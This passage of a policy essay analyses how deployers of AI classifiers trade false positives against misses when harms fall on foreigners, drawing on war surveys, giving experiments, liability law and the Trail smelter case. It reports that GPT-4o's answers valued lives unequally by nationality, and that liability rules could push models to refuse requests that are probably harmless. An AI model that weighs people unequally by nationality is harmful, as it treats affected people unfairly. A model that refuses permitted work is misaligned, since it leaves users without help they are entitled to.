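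People may also accept more civilian deaths for reasons other than discounting foreigners. In a study reported by PsyPost (2026), right-leaning participants regularly accepted more civilian casualties than left-leaning ones. The gap was about the same whether the victims belonged to an enemy, an ally or a made-up country, and whether participants imagined themselves as citizens of the attacking nation or as unaffiliated observers. The best explanation was that left-leaning people put more weight on avoiding harm and on fairness to individuals. Two officials can therefore choose different thresholds even if both treat foreigners the same as everyone else. To measure an outsider weight, an experiment has to vary the victims' nationality and hold everything else constant.

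### How the question changes the answer

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery think Sagan and Valentino's surveys make Americans look more callous than they are. They reran a question from another of these surveys, about a hypothetical war with Iran. In the original, people had to choose between bombing an Iranian city full of civilians and continuing to lose American troops in a ground war. The results appeared to show that Americans would support the bombing even if it killed up to two million people.

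When Carpenter and Montgomery asked an open question instead, most respondents rejected both options. According to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, these respondents wanted negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets, and many expressed disbelief at the idea of attacking a city. Over 80% agreed strongly or somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. Respondents who were first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve the bombing, whatever they knew about the law. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) concludes that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life.

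Carpenter's earlier account, *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), adds that cues about the Geneva Conventions reversed the original result. Among the minority who still preferred to target civilians, 12% gave reasons to the effect that the victims deserved it, and this fell to 6% with the open question. She also objects to Sagan's team writing of a "shocking willingness to support the killing of enemy civilians" when presenting a survey about attacking North Korea, which 77% of respondents had opposed.

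In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) found that asking Americans in a survey for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of the law. Respondents who had just considered bombing an Iranian city were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than those who answered the legal question first. Telling people about earlier survey results could also increase support for war crimes.

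These replications did not test the Afghan trade-off between soldiers and villagers. Bombing a city to kill its inhabitants is plainly a crime, so a reminder of the law gives respondents a clear answer. An artillery strike on a chemical weapons laboratory that also kills villagers is a harder case, and the reminder may have less effect. Sagan and Valentino cite some evidence for this from research on drone strikes by Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace, in which arguments that the strikes broke international law reduced support by only 6% to 8%. Even when told that the strikes were illegal, over 40% of the public approved of them, almost twice as many as opposed them.

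Most polls about air strikes hardly mention civilian casualties. OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians* draws the conclusion in its title from a poll that told 3,000 American adults that the strikes protect American lives but also kill some civilians. The researchers surveyed 2,000 people who represented the general public and, separately, 1,000 who had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 primaries.

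Choosing a threshold is much like answering the original Iran survey, because it lets a deployer choose only between more false positives and more missed cases. Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents found other options once they could answer freely, and a deployer usually has some too. It can pay for better data, add a human check or make each mistake less harmful, as Meta did when it withheld strikes against users' accounts. An organisation that discusses only the threshold may look, and become, more willing to harm outsiders than it would be if somebody asked how to avoid the harm.

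The finding about legal reminders is less comforting, because someone has to give the reminder. As Montgomery put it, "Norms matter when they are invoked", and Carpenter expects generals and human rights groups to invoke them before a real war. But when British police forces asked to return to their old face-matching threshold, the data protection regulator didn't yet know about the bias, so it could not remind anyone of the law.

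### Harming foreigners and failing to help them

Most people judge harm by action more severely than harm by inaction, and the difference seems to be especially large when the victims are foreign. The psychologist Jonathan Baron writes in *Why cutting life-saving foreign aid could look bad* (2025) that participants in his research were not very concerned about failing to help foreigners but were much more upset by direct harm to them. When the victims were compatriots, participants disapproved of failing to help as well as of direct harm. Baron cautions that the experiment was not the same as real life.

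Baron's earlier paper, *Parochialism as a result of cognitive biases* (2012), similarly describes people sacrificing their own interests for their group, especially when this hurts outsiders through omission rather than action. Israeli psychologists reached a similar result about social distance in general. According to Pacific Standard's *Do Unto Others?*, people feel bound not to injure anyone, but whether they condemn a failure to help depends largely on how close they feel to the person in need.

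A false positive is usually an act, such as the police stopping someone, Instagram hiding a comment or an army firing a missile. A missed case is usually an omission, because the system raises no alarm and something bad happens that it might have prevented. If Baron's finding carries over, people should object fairly strongly when a system wrongly flags foreigners, and much less when it fails to protect them. Outsiders would then be better protected against false positives than a single weight for all harm to outsiders suggests.

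There are exceptions in both directions. When an AI developer mistakenly releases a dangerous model, that is an act, while needlessly delaying a release is an omission. Bank software that wrongly rejects a foreign applicant only withholds something. The distinction can be fine, as Baron's example of foreign aid shows. He argues that cancelling aid is an act, like switching off a respirator, because the aid would have continued if nobody had done anything. By that reasoning, software that wrongly cuts off a pension does active harm, while software that wrongly turns down a new claim merely fails to help, even though both people may go equally hungry.

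The Afghan experiment is a reason not to rely too much on this protection. Firing artillery at a village is a very clear case of actively harming people, yet half the respondents chose it over losing 5 soldiers. People may dislike harming foreigners but still do it when the alternative harms their own side.

Intention also affects how people weigh civilian deaths. In a dissertation described by Inkstick, Roblin used six survey experiments, two on nationally representative samples, to compare deaths that the attacker intended, could foresee or caused by accident. Support for using force was highest when the deaths were accidental and lowest when they were intentional. A false positive can be seen as either accidental or foreseeable. Each mistake seems accidental because nobody at a police force means to match an innocent person, but a force that knows its error rate can foresee roughly how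 many mistakes it will make each month. People who review errors one at a time will probably judge them more leniently than people who see the monthly total.

Deployers can also make an act feel like an omission without meaning to. Someone who keeps the supplier's default threshold may feel they have not done anything, even if the default is far too low for the people the system now scans. Police chiefs who restore an old setting may feel that they are only undoing a change. When software, an operator and an investigating officer are all involved, the operator and the officer can each attribute the harmful act to another part of the chain.

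### Splitting money with a stranger abroad

Much of this evidence comes from asking Americans about war. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports a survey about giving money away, conducted in 60 countries that hold about 85% of the world's population. In 2020 and early 2021, interviewers asked 63,788 people to imagine that they had earned $1,000, converted to local currency and adjusted for national income, and had to give all of it away. They could divide it between a random stranger from their own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world, and were told to assume that both had the same standard of living.

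Across countries, the foreign stranger got 37.5% on average, or $375 against $625 for the compatriot. The study's model turns this into a weight. If each extra dollar is worth less to a person the more they already have, and its value falls in proportion (the logarithmic form that economists often use), a giver who counts a foreigner at weight w will choose shares so that

w = foreigner's share / compatriot's share = 375/625 = 0.6.

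If the value of extra money falls twice as fast as assumed, the weight is 0.6 squared, or 0.36. The weight is also based on an average split, and people differ a great deal. About a quarter of respondents divided the money equally in every question they answered, including those about family and friends.

Nationality explains little of that variation. A broader measure also covers choices between a friend, relative or neighbour and a stranger in the same country. On that measure, people in China, India and Israel gave the more distant person about 26%, and Ethiopians gave about 46%. But differences between countries accounted for only 8.4% of the variation between individuals. A country's income per head was unrelated to how much its people gave the foreigner. A deployer's home country is therefore a poor guide to how much its staff care about people abroad.

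Respondents also seemed to think that favouring compatriots was right. Some were asked what they considered morally right rather than what they would do, and across all the questions this lowered the share for the closer person by just 0.6 percentage points. If most people saw favouritism as a weakness, the difference should have been larger. Appealing to a deployer's conscience might therefore achieve less than one would hope.

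The money was imaginary, although American respondents had made similar choices with real money in earlier tests. The researchers also corrected the answers of about 7% of respondents who had consistently given more to the distant person, because it seemed that many of them had misunderstood or that the interviewer had recorded their answers the wrong way round. The uncorrected data give very similar results for nearly all the study's analyses.

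*Cross-national willingness to share* (2025), a press release on work by Vanessa Clemens and colleagues, describes a sharing game with 6,182 people from 25 nations. Participants favoured their compatriots but still shared substantially with foreigners, and they treated some nationalities better than others.

These weights are very different from those in the Afghan survey. The table shows how each would affect a deployer's threshold if the deployer weighed victims the same way. It assumes that a false positive does four times as much harm as a missed case, that false positives hurt only foreigners, and that missed cases hurt only compatriots.

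| Evidence | Outsider weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All harm counted in full | 1 | 0.80 |
| Money split, logarithmic value | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Money split, value falls twice as fast | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Would kill 200 civilians to save 50 soldiers | Below 0.25 | Below 0.50 |
| Would kill 200 civilians to save 5 soldiers | Below 0.025 | Below 0.09 |

The act and omission finding makes the gap more puzzling. It suggests that people should excuse giving a foreigner less money, which is a failure to help, more easily than killing villagers, which is an act. Yet people were far more generous to foreigners in the money question. The likeliest reason is that the money question involved two anonymous strangers in no danger, while the Afghanistan question required respondents to let their own soldiers die in a war to spare villagers. A bank deciding whether to block payments to people abroad is probably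 closer to the first situation, and an army choosing targets is closer to the second. A police force or platform responding to an attack is in between, and may move towards the second as the public gets more frightened.

### Whether officials differ from the public

The people who set thresholds are mostly professionals, and training might make them more careful with outsiders' lives or more accustomed to outsiders' deaths. One study presented two wartime scenarios to academic experts, military officers and 960 American citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. Even the experts disagreed among themselves, according to CFHU, the Canadian fundraising arm of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The level of agreement also differed widely between Americans and non-Americans, both among academics and among officers.

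If experts on the law of war cannot agree on an acceptable number of deaths, a rule that leaves the number to professional judgement will give different results depending on who is on duty. This is a reason to write down the threshold or the cost ratio, though a written number can still be a bad one, as the reported allowances for bystander deaths in Gaza may have been.

The same study found that Israeli officers were less tolerant of high civilian casualties than American officers, as the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* also reports. Dill and colleagues found that the Israeli public was more willing than the American public to protect its own forces at civilians' expense. These findings are compatible because the first concerns how many civilians may die for a military gain, while the second concerns whether soldiers or civilians should bear a risk. An Israeli could consistently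 refuse to kill many civilians for a modest target and also refuse to send conscripts into a house to spare civilians.

These two studies can't show whether Israeli officers are more restrained than Israeli civilians, because the officers and civilians answered different questions. Officers' answers about hypothetical strikes also reveal little about what they do under pressure. The Israeli officers who described Lavender reported bystander allowances that most people would consider high.

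### AI models that make the choice themselves

When an AI agent decides whether to block a payment or report a suspicion, it trades false alarms against misses, and its choices imply a cost ratio just as a person's do. Researchers can measure that ratio more easily in a model than in a person, because a model can answer thousands of nearly identical cases. They state the probability that the condition is present and raise it step by step until the model starts to act. The probability at that point is the model's threshold, and it determines the implied cost ratio.

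To get an outsider weight, the researchers repeat the test and change only the nationality of the people a false positive would hurt. Suppose a model's threshold for acting is 0.8 when those people are Americans and 0.6 when they are Kenyans. The cost ratios are 4 and 1.5, so the model gives Kenyans 1.5/4, or 0.375, times the weight it gives Americans. This division cancels out the model's ratings of how bad the two errors are, as long as those ratings are the same in both versions.

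Direct evidence shows that language models' answers can vary with nationality, although it concerns the value of lives rather than error thresholds. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculated exchange rates from the answers. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones. They also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. GPT-4o's answers therefore placed a lower value on lives in its developer's own country, whereas one would expect a human deployer to favour compatriots.

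GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its rankings may not hold for the models that companies use now. It also had to choose which of two groups to save, a forced choice like those in the Iran survey, and the resulting ranking may not affect how it handles ordinary cases. But a deployer that hands decisions to a model takes on whatever weights the model gives to different groups, and will not learn them from its overall accuracy. Testing for these weights costs much less than surveying police officers.

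### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Researchers have studied how people set thresholds and how they value foreigners, but no published experiment appears to have let people set a classifier's threshold while varying how distant the wrongly flagged people were. The closest evidence, from the Afghan survey, concerns a single attack with known deaths, whereas a threshold is a standing rule whose errors will affect people nobody can name in advance.

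Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. Participants would see how many false positives and missed cases each setting produces, and choose one setting. The researchers would randomly vary whether each error hurts people in the participants' own country or abroad. The table uses invented weights to show what two theories predict when a false positive does four times the harm of a missed case. Under the first, people count all harm to foreigners at 0.25 of its full value. Under the second, they count harm they do to foreigners by acting at 0.8 of its full value, and harm to foreigners they fail to prevent at 0.2.

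| False positives hurt | Missed cases hurt | Foreign losses count a quarter | Acts count more than omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatriots | Compatriots | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Foreigners | Compatriots | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Compatriots | Foreigners | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Foreigners | Foreigners | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The last row, where both errors fall on people in a foreign country, best distinguishes the theories. If people apply a single weight to outsiders, the two discounts cancel. If they discount omissions more than acts, the system will flag too few cases there, for instance by leaving up threats against people in that country. The third row would look almost the same under either theory.

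The experiment should let participants do more than set the threshold, since Carpenter and Montgomery's respondents behaved so differently when they had other choices. Participants could spend part of their payment on a more accurate system, which would also test whether people underinvest in accuracy when the errors harm foreigners. Researchers could also use a conjoint experiment, which would vary the size of each harm, its probability and the victims' country at the same time. *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* combined that method with written scenarios in a survey of 3,000 American citizens about military decisions. The most useful participants for studying thresholds would be the police operators, content moderators and analysts who already deal with the results of thresholds.

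## Making deployers pay: liability, taxes and harm across borders

A deployer that has to pay for the harm it does to outsiders can set a sensible threshold without caring about them. Courts can make it pay through damages, and governments through taxes. Both remedies require somebody to detect the errors and to have power over the deployer. Those conditions often aren't met when an AI system wrongly flags someone, especially if that person lives in another country.

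### Strict liability and damage multipliers

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm must pay for it, however careful they were. If courts award victims their full losses, a deployer that cares only about money has an outsider weight equal to the chance that it will have to pay.

Suppose a false positive does 4 units of harm to an outsider and a false negative costs the deployer 1 unit. If the deployer compensates every victim in full, its best threshold is 0.8. If it compensates only one in ten, a false positive costs it 0.4 units on average, and its best threshold falls to 0.4 / (0.4 + 1), or about 0.29.

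The usual correction is to divide the damages by the chance that a victim is compensated. If one victim in ten is compensated, a court would award that victim 40 for a loss of 4. A false positive would again cost the deployer 4 on average, and the threshold would return to 0.8. The court wouldn't have to understand the classifier or choose the threshold. But it would have to know what share of victims win compensation, and court records don't include victims who never sue.

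A single multiplier also works badly if some victims sue more readily than others. Suppose one in four local victims gets compensation but only one in fifty foreign victims does. Tenfold damages then give locals a weight of 2.5 and foreigners a weight of 0.2, so the deployer sets its threshold at 0.91 for locals and 0.44 for foreigners. The right multipliers would be 4 for locals and 50 for foreigners, but few courts would award a foreigner twelve times as much as a local for the same injury.

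Liability for only one kind of error can even make a correct threshold wrong. Suppose a bank bears a quarter of the harm from wrongly blocked payments and a quarter of the harm from missed fraud. Because the two shares are equal, its threshold is still the correct 0.8. If a new law makes the bank pay in full for wrongly blocked payments and changes nothing else, its threshold rises to 0.94 and it lets too much fraud through.

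Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), raises a similar objection to strict liability for AI developers. A developer would pay for harm to third parties but would not collect the benefits they receive. It would therefore have a strong reason to make its model refuse a request for code that could serve a malicious purpose, even if the user is probably harmless. Some economists would offset this with a subsidy. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about that code, and that a subsidy for each useful ability would be very hard to run.

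### Negligence and how much the system is used

Under negligence, a deployer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In the earlier example, spending x per use on accuracy leaves an expected harm of 100 / (1 + x), and the best amount to spend is 9. The table uses this example to compare negligence with strict liability. It assumes that a court treats 9 as reasonable care, that a negligent deployer owes the whole loss, and that the deployer bears none of the harm unless a court makes it pay.

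| Rule | Victims able to claim | Spent on accuracy per use | Harm per use | Cost to deployer per use | Total cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | All | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Negligence | All | 9 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Strict liability | Half | 6.1 | 14.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Negligence | Half | 9 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Either rule | One in ten | 2.2 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 33.8 |
| Strict liability, tenfold damages | One in ten | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |

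When every victim can claim, both rules lead to the right level of care. But a careful deployer owes nothing under negligence, so it will run the system whenever one more use brings in more than 9, even though each use costs 19 once harm to victims is counted. Negligence does better when only half the victims can claim, because a deployer that spends even slightly too little on care becomes liable. In this example, negligence keeps working until fewer than one victim in four can claim, at which point the deployer saves money by being careless and paying the few who sue.

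Ramakrishnan argues, against the standard view, that negligence can limit how much of an activity people do. He says that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. He is responding to the law professor Gabriel Weil, who had argued that negligence is no help when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan cites an American case that held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

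That is convincing for a decision to release a model or switch on a system, but less so for a decision about how much to use it. Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury hold a driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route. Judges would probably be just as reluctant to decide whether the British police should run 25,000 face searches a month or 15,000.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) notes that many scholars think liability law will struggle with AI because nobody can trace how a model reached its output. Courts could deal more easily with a badly set threshold, provided the deployer keeps the scores. In the laboratory tests of the police software, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 produced a false candidate in another 104 of every 1,000 searches for people not in the database. If a court held that a careful deployer would not go below 0.80, people wrongly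 matched in those additional searches could show that carelessness caused the match. People wrongly matched with scores above 0.80 would have a claim only under strict liability.

### Victims without a claim

Someone whose custody photograph comes up in a police search may never hear about it, and Instagram did not tell users when it hid their comments. If nobody claims, the deployer pays nothing, however large the damages multiplier. Telling people that a system has flagged them would help more than raising damages, because if even one in ten of them claims, a multiplier can make up for the claims the others don't bring.

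Other victims know who harmed them but cannot sue. American law lets people sue the federal government for some kinds of negligence, but it excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from wartime combat. Both exclusions seem to apply to the families of the children killed at the school in Minab. Courts in other countries generally refuse to judge a foreign state's military acts, a principle known as state immunity. Armies sometimes make voluntary payments to bereaved families, but these do little to change an army's incentives because the army decides whether to pay and how much.

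Even where people can sue a public body, damages may have little effect on its threshold. A police force pays them from public money, and the chief who chose the threshold loses nothing personally. The calculation above assumes that whoever sets the threshold bears the cost.

### Harms too large for the firm to pay

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability deters the worst disasters less effectively. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The first three columns of the table come from his figures, in millions of dollars. The last two add the expected damage, first as the firm would count it under strict liability and then in full.

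| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The firm chooses the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones are best for everyone. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the firm a better incentive, since extra care can free it from liability altogether.

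On these figures, negligence solves only part of the problem. If courts require the advanced measures, the firm will adopt them, because spending 50 to escape liability is cheaper than facing an expected cost of 60. If courts require the comprehensive measures, compliance costs 200, so a firm that cares only about expected profit will still choose the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. A court that demanded the right level of care would therefore get less safety than one that demanded too little, although managers who dread bankruptcy might comply anyway.

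*Product Safety in the Age of AI*, by Chen and Hua, models products such as self-driving cars, where the AI can be allowed to do more or less of the task without a human. The AI may cause ordinary accidents, but also a disaster too large for full liability to be practical. Because the firm wouldn't pay for all the harm from a disaster, it may give the AI too much autonomy. Chen and Hua find that making the firm pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can correct this and leave society better off, even if it discourages some research.

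The extra liability has limits. Chen and Hua find that the right liability rule can produce efficient autonomy and efficient research into the AI's general safety, but not when the research is aimed specifically at preventing disasters. In that case, regulation that limits the risk can work better.

### Liability can discourage investigation

A developer that tests for a danger can later use the tests to show that it was careful. But the same records may help victims prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and thinks strict liability would make the problem worse. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download its model. Victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove that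 the attacker used a downloaded model than one running on the developer's servers, which can log its use. The need to prove causation therefore gives the developer a reason to allow downloads, the riskier option.

*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies medical AI whose developers can design both the advice it gives and the record on which future liability depends. A police force can similarly shape the record by not logging its face searches, which leaves an innocent person unable to find out which score led officers to their door.

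One response is to give companies immunity from liability if they are open about their practices. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares this with ordinary liability and with funds that compensate victims regardless of who was at fault. Immunity would remove the reason to hide a bad test result, but also much of the financial reason to act on it. Ramakrishnan instead wants to give government bodies or neutral experts the power to make sure developers investigate. That seems better for errors that only the company can find, such as the false murder tip that Anthropic discovered in its own logs after 72 days.

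### Developers or operators

Often one organisation builds an AI system and another uses it, and they can shift liability between them by contract. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, says frontier developers routinely pass liability to businesses that have little ability to test the model or prevent harm. Its template bill would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

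De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system and can check its output at some cost. Making the expert liable for harm gives them the right incentives to check the output and choose between a safe and a risky course of action. But the developer has a reason to invest in accuracy only if it is liable itself. The paper concludes that the expert should be liable only when human checking is critical, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough not to need checking.

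In the model, a more accurate system can make things worse by leading experts to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile, and experts who are better at checking can lead the developer to invest less in accuracy. Moving liability to the developer can also reduce adoption, because experts know they will have little reason to check, but they still fear for their reputations if something goes wrong.

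The model does not include a threshold, but liability's effect on a threshold depends on who controls it. In Britain, Cognitec supplied the face-matching software and the police chose the threshold. Liability for Cognitec alone would encourage it to improve the scores or block the lowest thresholds, but would give the police no reason of their own to choose a higher one. English law may already allow claims against both. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law, thinks the developer, the deployer or both would very probably be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen that kind of act.

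### Taxes on errors and taxes on AI

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments should tax activities that harm third parties. The tax should equal the harm, so that the person deciding pays for all of it. For a classifier, this means charging the deployer 4 units for each false positive, which restores the threshold of 0.8. The tax applies whether or not the victims sue, live in the country or know about the error.

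To tax false positives, someone has to count them. A tax office could estimate the number by checking a random sample of flags. If 8% of the sample were wrong and the deployer had flagged 10,000 people, the deployer would owe tax on 800 false positives. This would be practical for a bank's fraud filter but much harder for a list of military targets.

Most current proposals tax something easier to measure. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) describe Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, and a Virginia tax tied to data centres' electricity use. Such taxes can pay for public services or discourage energy use, but they would leave a deployer's threshold of 0.29 unchanged, because a deployer that pays the same tax whether its flags are right or wrong has no new reason to avoid false positives.

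Faivre and Cen see three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to pay for regulators. They doubt that taxes suit rights violations such as privacy loss and discrimination, which are among the main harms of a wrongful match. A tax may therefore be most useful here as funding for regulators, since it could pay for audits of deployers that victims cannot sue.

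### Insurers that choose the threshold

An insurer that pays for a deployer's errors has a financial interest in where the threshold is set. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) proposes contracts that cover AI providers only if they use a threshold chosen to limit the worst losses. In its breast cancer screening example, a missed cancer that leads to a lawsuit costs close to $1 million on average, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. If every missed cancer led to such a payment, costs would be lowest if the system flagged patients whose chance of cancer was above 0.12%. If only one in fifty did, that threshold would rise to 5.7%.

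Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki measure tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases. A firm that set its threshold to maximise accuracy faced 77% more tail risk in screening than one that set it to limit the worst losses, and 297% more in diagnosing patients already under investigation. Insurance benefited well-calibrated firms modestly and badly calibrated ones much more, partly because it forced the latter to change their thresholds. Some firms whose calibration fell in between would lose from a strict requirement.

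Insurance is promising because an insurer can check a threshold much more easily than whether a doctor is paying attention. But an insurer will mainly want to avoid errors that lead to claims, so any bias in who can claim will carry over into the thresholds it favours. If missed cases lead to lawsuits and wrongly flagged foreigners cannot sue, the insurer will push the threshold down, which increases false positives.

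### Bargaining when the victims are unknown

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that people can sometimes solve such problems without courts or taxes. Suppose a low threshold is worth 20,000 a year to a deployer and does 3 units of harm to each of 10,000 outsiders, or 30,000 in total. If bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who has which rights, the threshold will go up whichever side the law favours, and the law will determine only who pays. Outsiders with no legal protection would pay the deployer between 20,000 and 30,000 to raise it. If the law protected them, the deployer would have to pay them at least 30,000 to keep it low, which is more than the low threshold is worth to the deployer.

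Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free. If it costs 5 to find and deal with each of 10,000 outsiders, a deal would cost 50,000 and nobody would attempt it. AI makes this worse because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. The British police would have to bargain with everyone in a database of 19 million photographs, and each person would prefer to let the others pay.

Neighbours can bargain more successfully when the damage is obvious. In the *Trail smelter case* (1941), the arbitrators Warren, Greenshields and Hostie describe a smelter at Northport, in Washington State, that bought the right to send smoke over nearby land from 16 landowners before 1908 and from another 34 between 1916 and 1921. The case concerned a larger smelter across the border in Canada, where bargaining worked for about two years and then stopped.

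### Canadian fumes on American farms

The smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, stood about seven miles north of the border. By 1930 it released about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month, and the fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley onto farms in Washington. J. H. Stroh, a farmer, made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that it was doing damage and paid some farmers.

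In August 1928 the farmers formed an association whose members could not settle without the written consent of most of its board, and no individual settlements followed. The association may have hoped to get a better deal by negotiating for everyone, but by then the dispute was moving to the two governments. They asked a joint commission to investigate and report non-binding findings. In 1931 the commission put the damage up to the start of 1932 at $350,000. The United States complained in 1933 that the damage was continuing, and in 1935 the two countries signed a convention. Canada paid the $350,000 under the convention, which left the rest to a three-member tribunal.

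The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938 for damage since 1932. In 1941 it found no further damage and set permanent controls on the smelter. It also stated the rule the case is famous for, that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The arbitrators knew of no international decision on air pollution, so they relied mainly on American Supreme Court cases between states. International lawyers have since extended the principle to other kinds of damage and call it the no-harm rule.

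No court had authority over both countries, so the tribunal could exist only with their consent. It had only the powers the convention gave it, and in that convention Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage. The tribunal did not decide claims by individual farmers, so Stroh needed his own government to take up his complaint and Canada's government to agree to arbitration. The final decision came fifteen years after he first complained.

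The controls may have mattered more than the money. The tribunal's experts measured the gas with balloons, aeroplanes and automatic recorders, and found that it collected above the valley overnight and came down when the morning sun warmed the ground. Cutting emissions in the early hours therefore prevented much of the damage. A regulator could similarly measure when a classifier's errors do most harm and require a stricter threshold at those times.

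### How far an AI error resembles smoke

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that AI harms cross borders in their origin as well as their effects. An error in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, it may be fairly clear whether the company is liable, but not whether the American developer is. In another, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts would hear the case and which country's laws would apply.

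A wrongful flag shares the basic problem of the Trail case, since someone in one country profits from an activity that hurts people in another. The differences mostly make the victims' position worse:

| | Trail smelter | Wrongful flag across a border |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One smelter | Often a developer, a deployer and others in several countries |
| Victims | Farmers who could see their damaged crops | People who may not know a system flagged them |
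| Evidence | Gas recorders run by both governments | Scores and logs held by the deployer |
| Scale | Serious damage in one valley | Often small losses to scattered people |

The last row matters because the Trail rule covers only serious cases. Ten thousand wrongly blocked payments may do more damage in total than the smelter did, but no government would start an international dispute over any single one. The missile strike on the school in Minab was certainly serious, but it could go to arbitration only if the United States agreed.

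Tran looks for better models in nuclear power and vaccination. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, the reactor's operator is liable without proof of fault, and victims bring their claims in the country where the accident happened. Compensation comes in layers of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. The total of €1.5 billion is less than 1% of the $200 billion disaster in Ramakrishnan's example. Tran also doubts that lawmakers could agree on one party to hold liable for AI, because so many parties contribute to each system and the smaller ones could not pay.

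During the COVID-19 pandemic, international no-fault schemes compensated people injured by vaccines, even in war zones and countries with weak courts. Such schemes are closer to what scattered foreign victims need. Tran worries that if governments back one for AI, taxpayers will bear the losses while companies keep the profits. A fund would also give deployers no reason to change their thresholds if they all paid the same contribution. Contributions would have to rise with each deployer's errors, which someone would still have to count.

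### What the new European rules cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It extends strict liability to software, including AI. Any person injured by a defective product may claim, whether or not they bought it, so a pedestrian hit by a defective self-driving car has the same right to claim as its owner. The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even if it is also used privately.

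Most of the errors in the cases above fall outside that list:

| Error | Likely result under the directive |
|---|---|
| A diagnostic tool misses a tumour and the patient's health suffers | Covered if the tool was defective |
| A wrongful face match leads to a 30-minute police stop | Not covered |
| A wrongful match leads to arrest and a diagnosed psychological illness | Possibly covered |
| A platform hides a harmless comment | Not covered, since the data still exists |
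| A platform deletes the only copy of a personal video | Arguable, if the loss has a financial value |
| A bank wrongly blocks a payment | Not covered, since the loss is purely financial |

Privacy violations and discrimination do not count on their own either, although victims may be able to claim under other laws, such as data protection law.

A person with a covered injury usually could not use the directive to claim against the organisation that chose the threshold. The directive makes manufacturers and some importers and sellers liable, but not a police force that buys the software and sets a low threshold. The force could become liable if it substantially modified the product, but choosing a setting that the manufacturer offers probably would not count. A company that develops a classifier for its own use does count as a manufacturer, so a platform like Meta could not avoid liability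 on that ground. Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have introduced a presumption of fault for organisations that operate AI, as De Chiara and colleagues explain, but the EU withdrew it.

The new rules do make claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. This helps when the manufacturer has a record and wants to hide it, but much less when it never kept one.

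The directive would also do little for people far from Europe. Courts often apply the law of the place where the damage happened, so someone injured in Kenya by a European company's software would probably have to rely on Kenyan law. If they won in a Kenyan court and the company had no assets in Kenya, they would still need a European court to enforce the judgment.

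## Whether outsiders' losses may count for less

A deployer that never has to pay outsiders for its errors must still decide how much their losses should count. Many deployers would say they owe more to their own customers or citizens. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far such loyalty may go, mostly when discussing foreign aid, war and pollution, but their answers also apply directly to the outsider weight.

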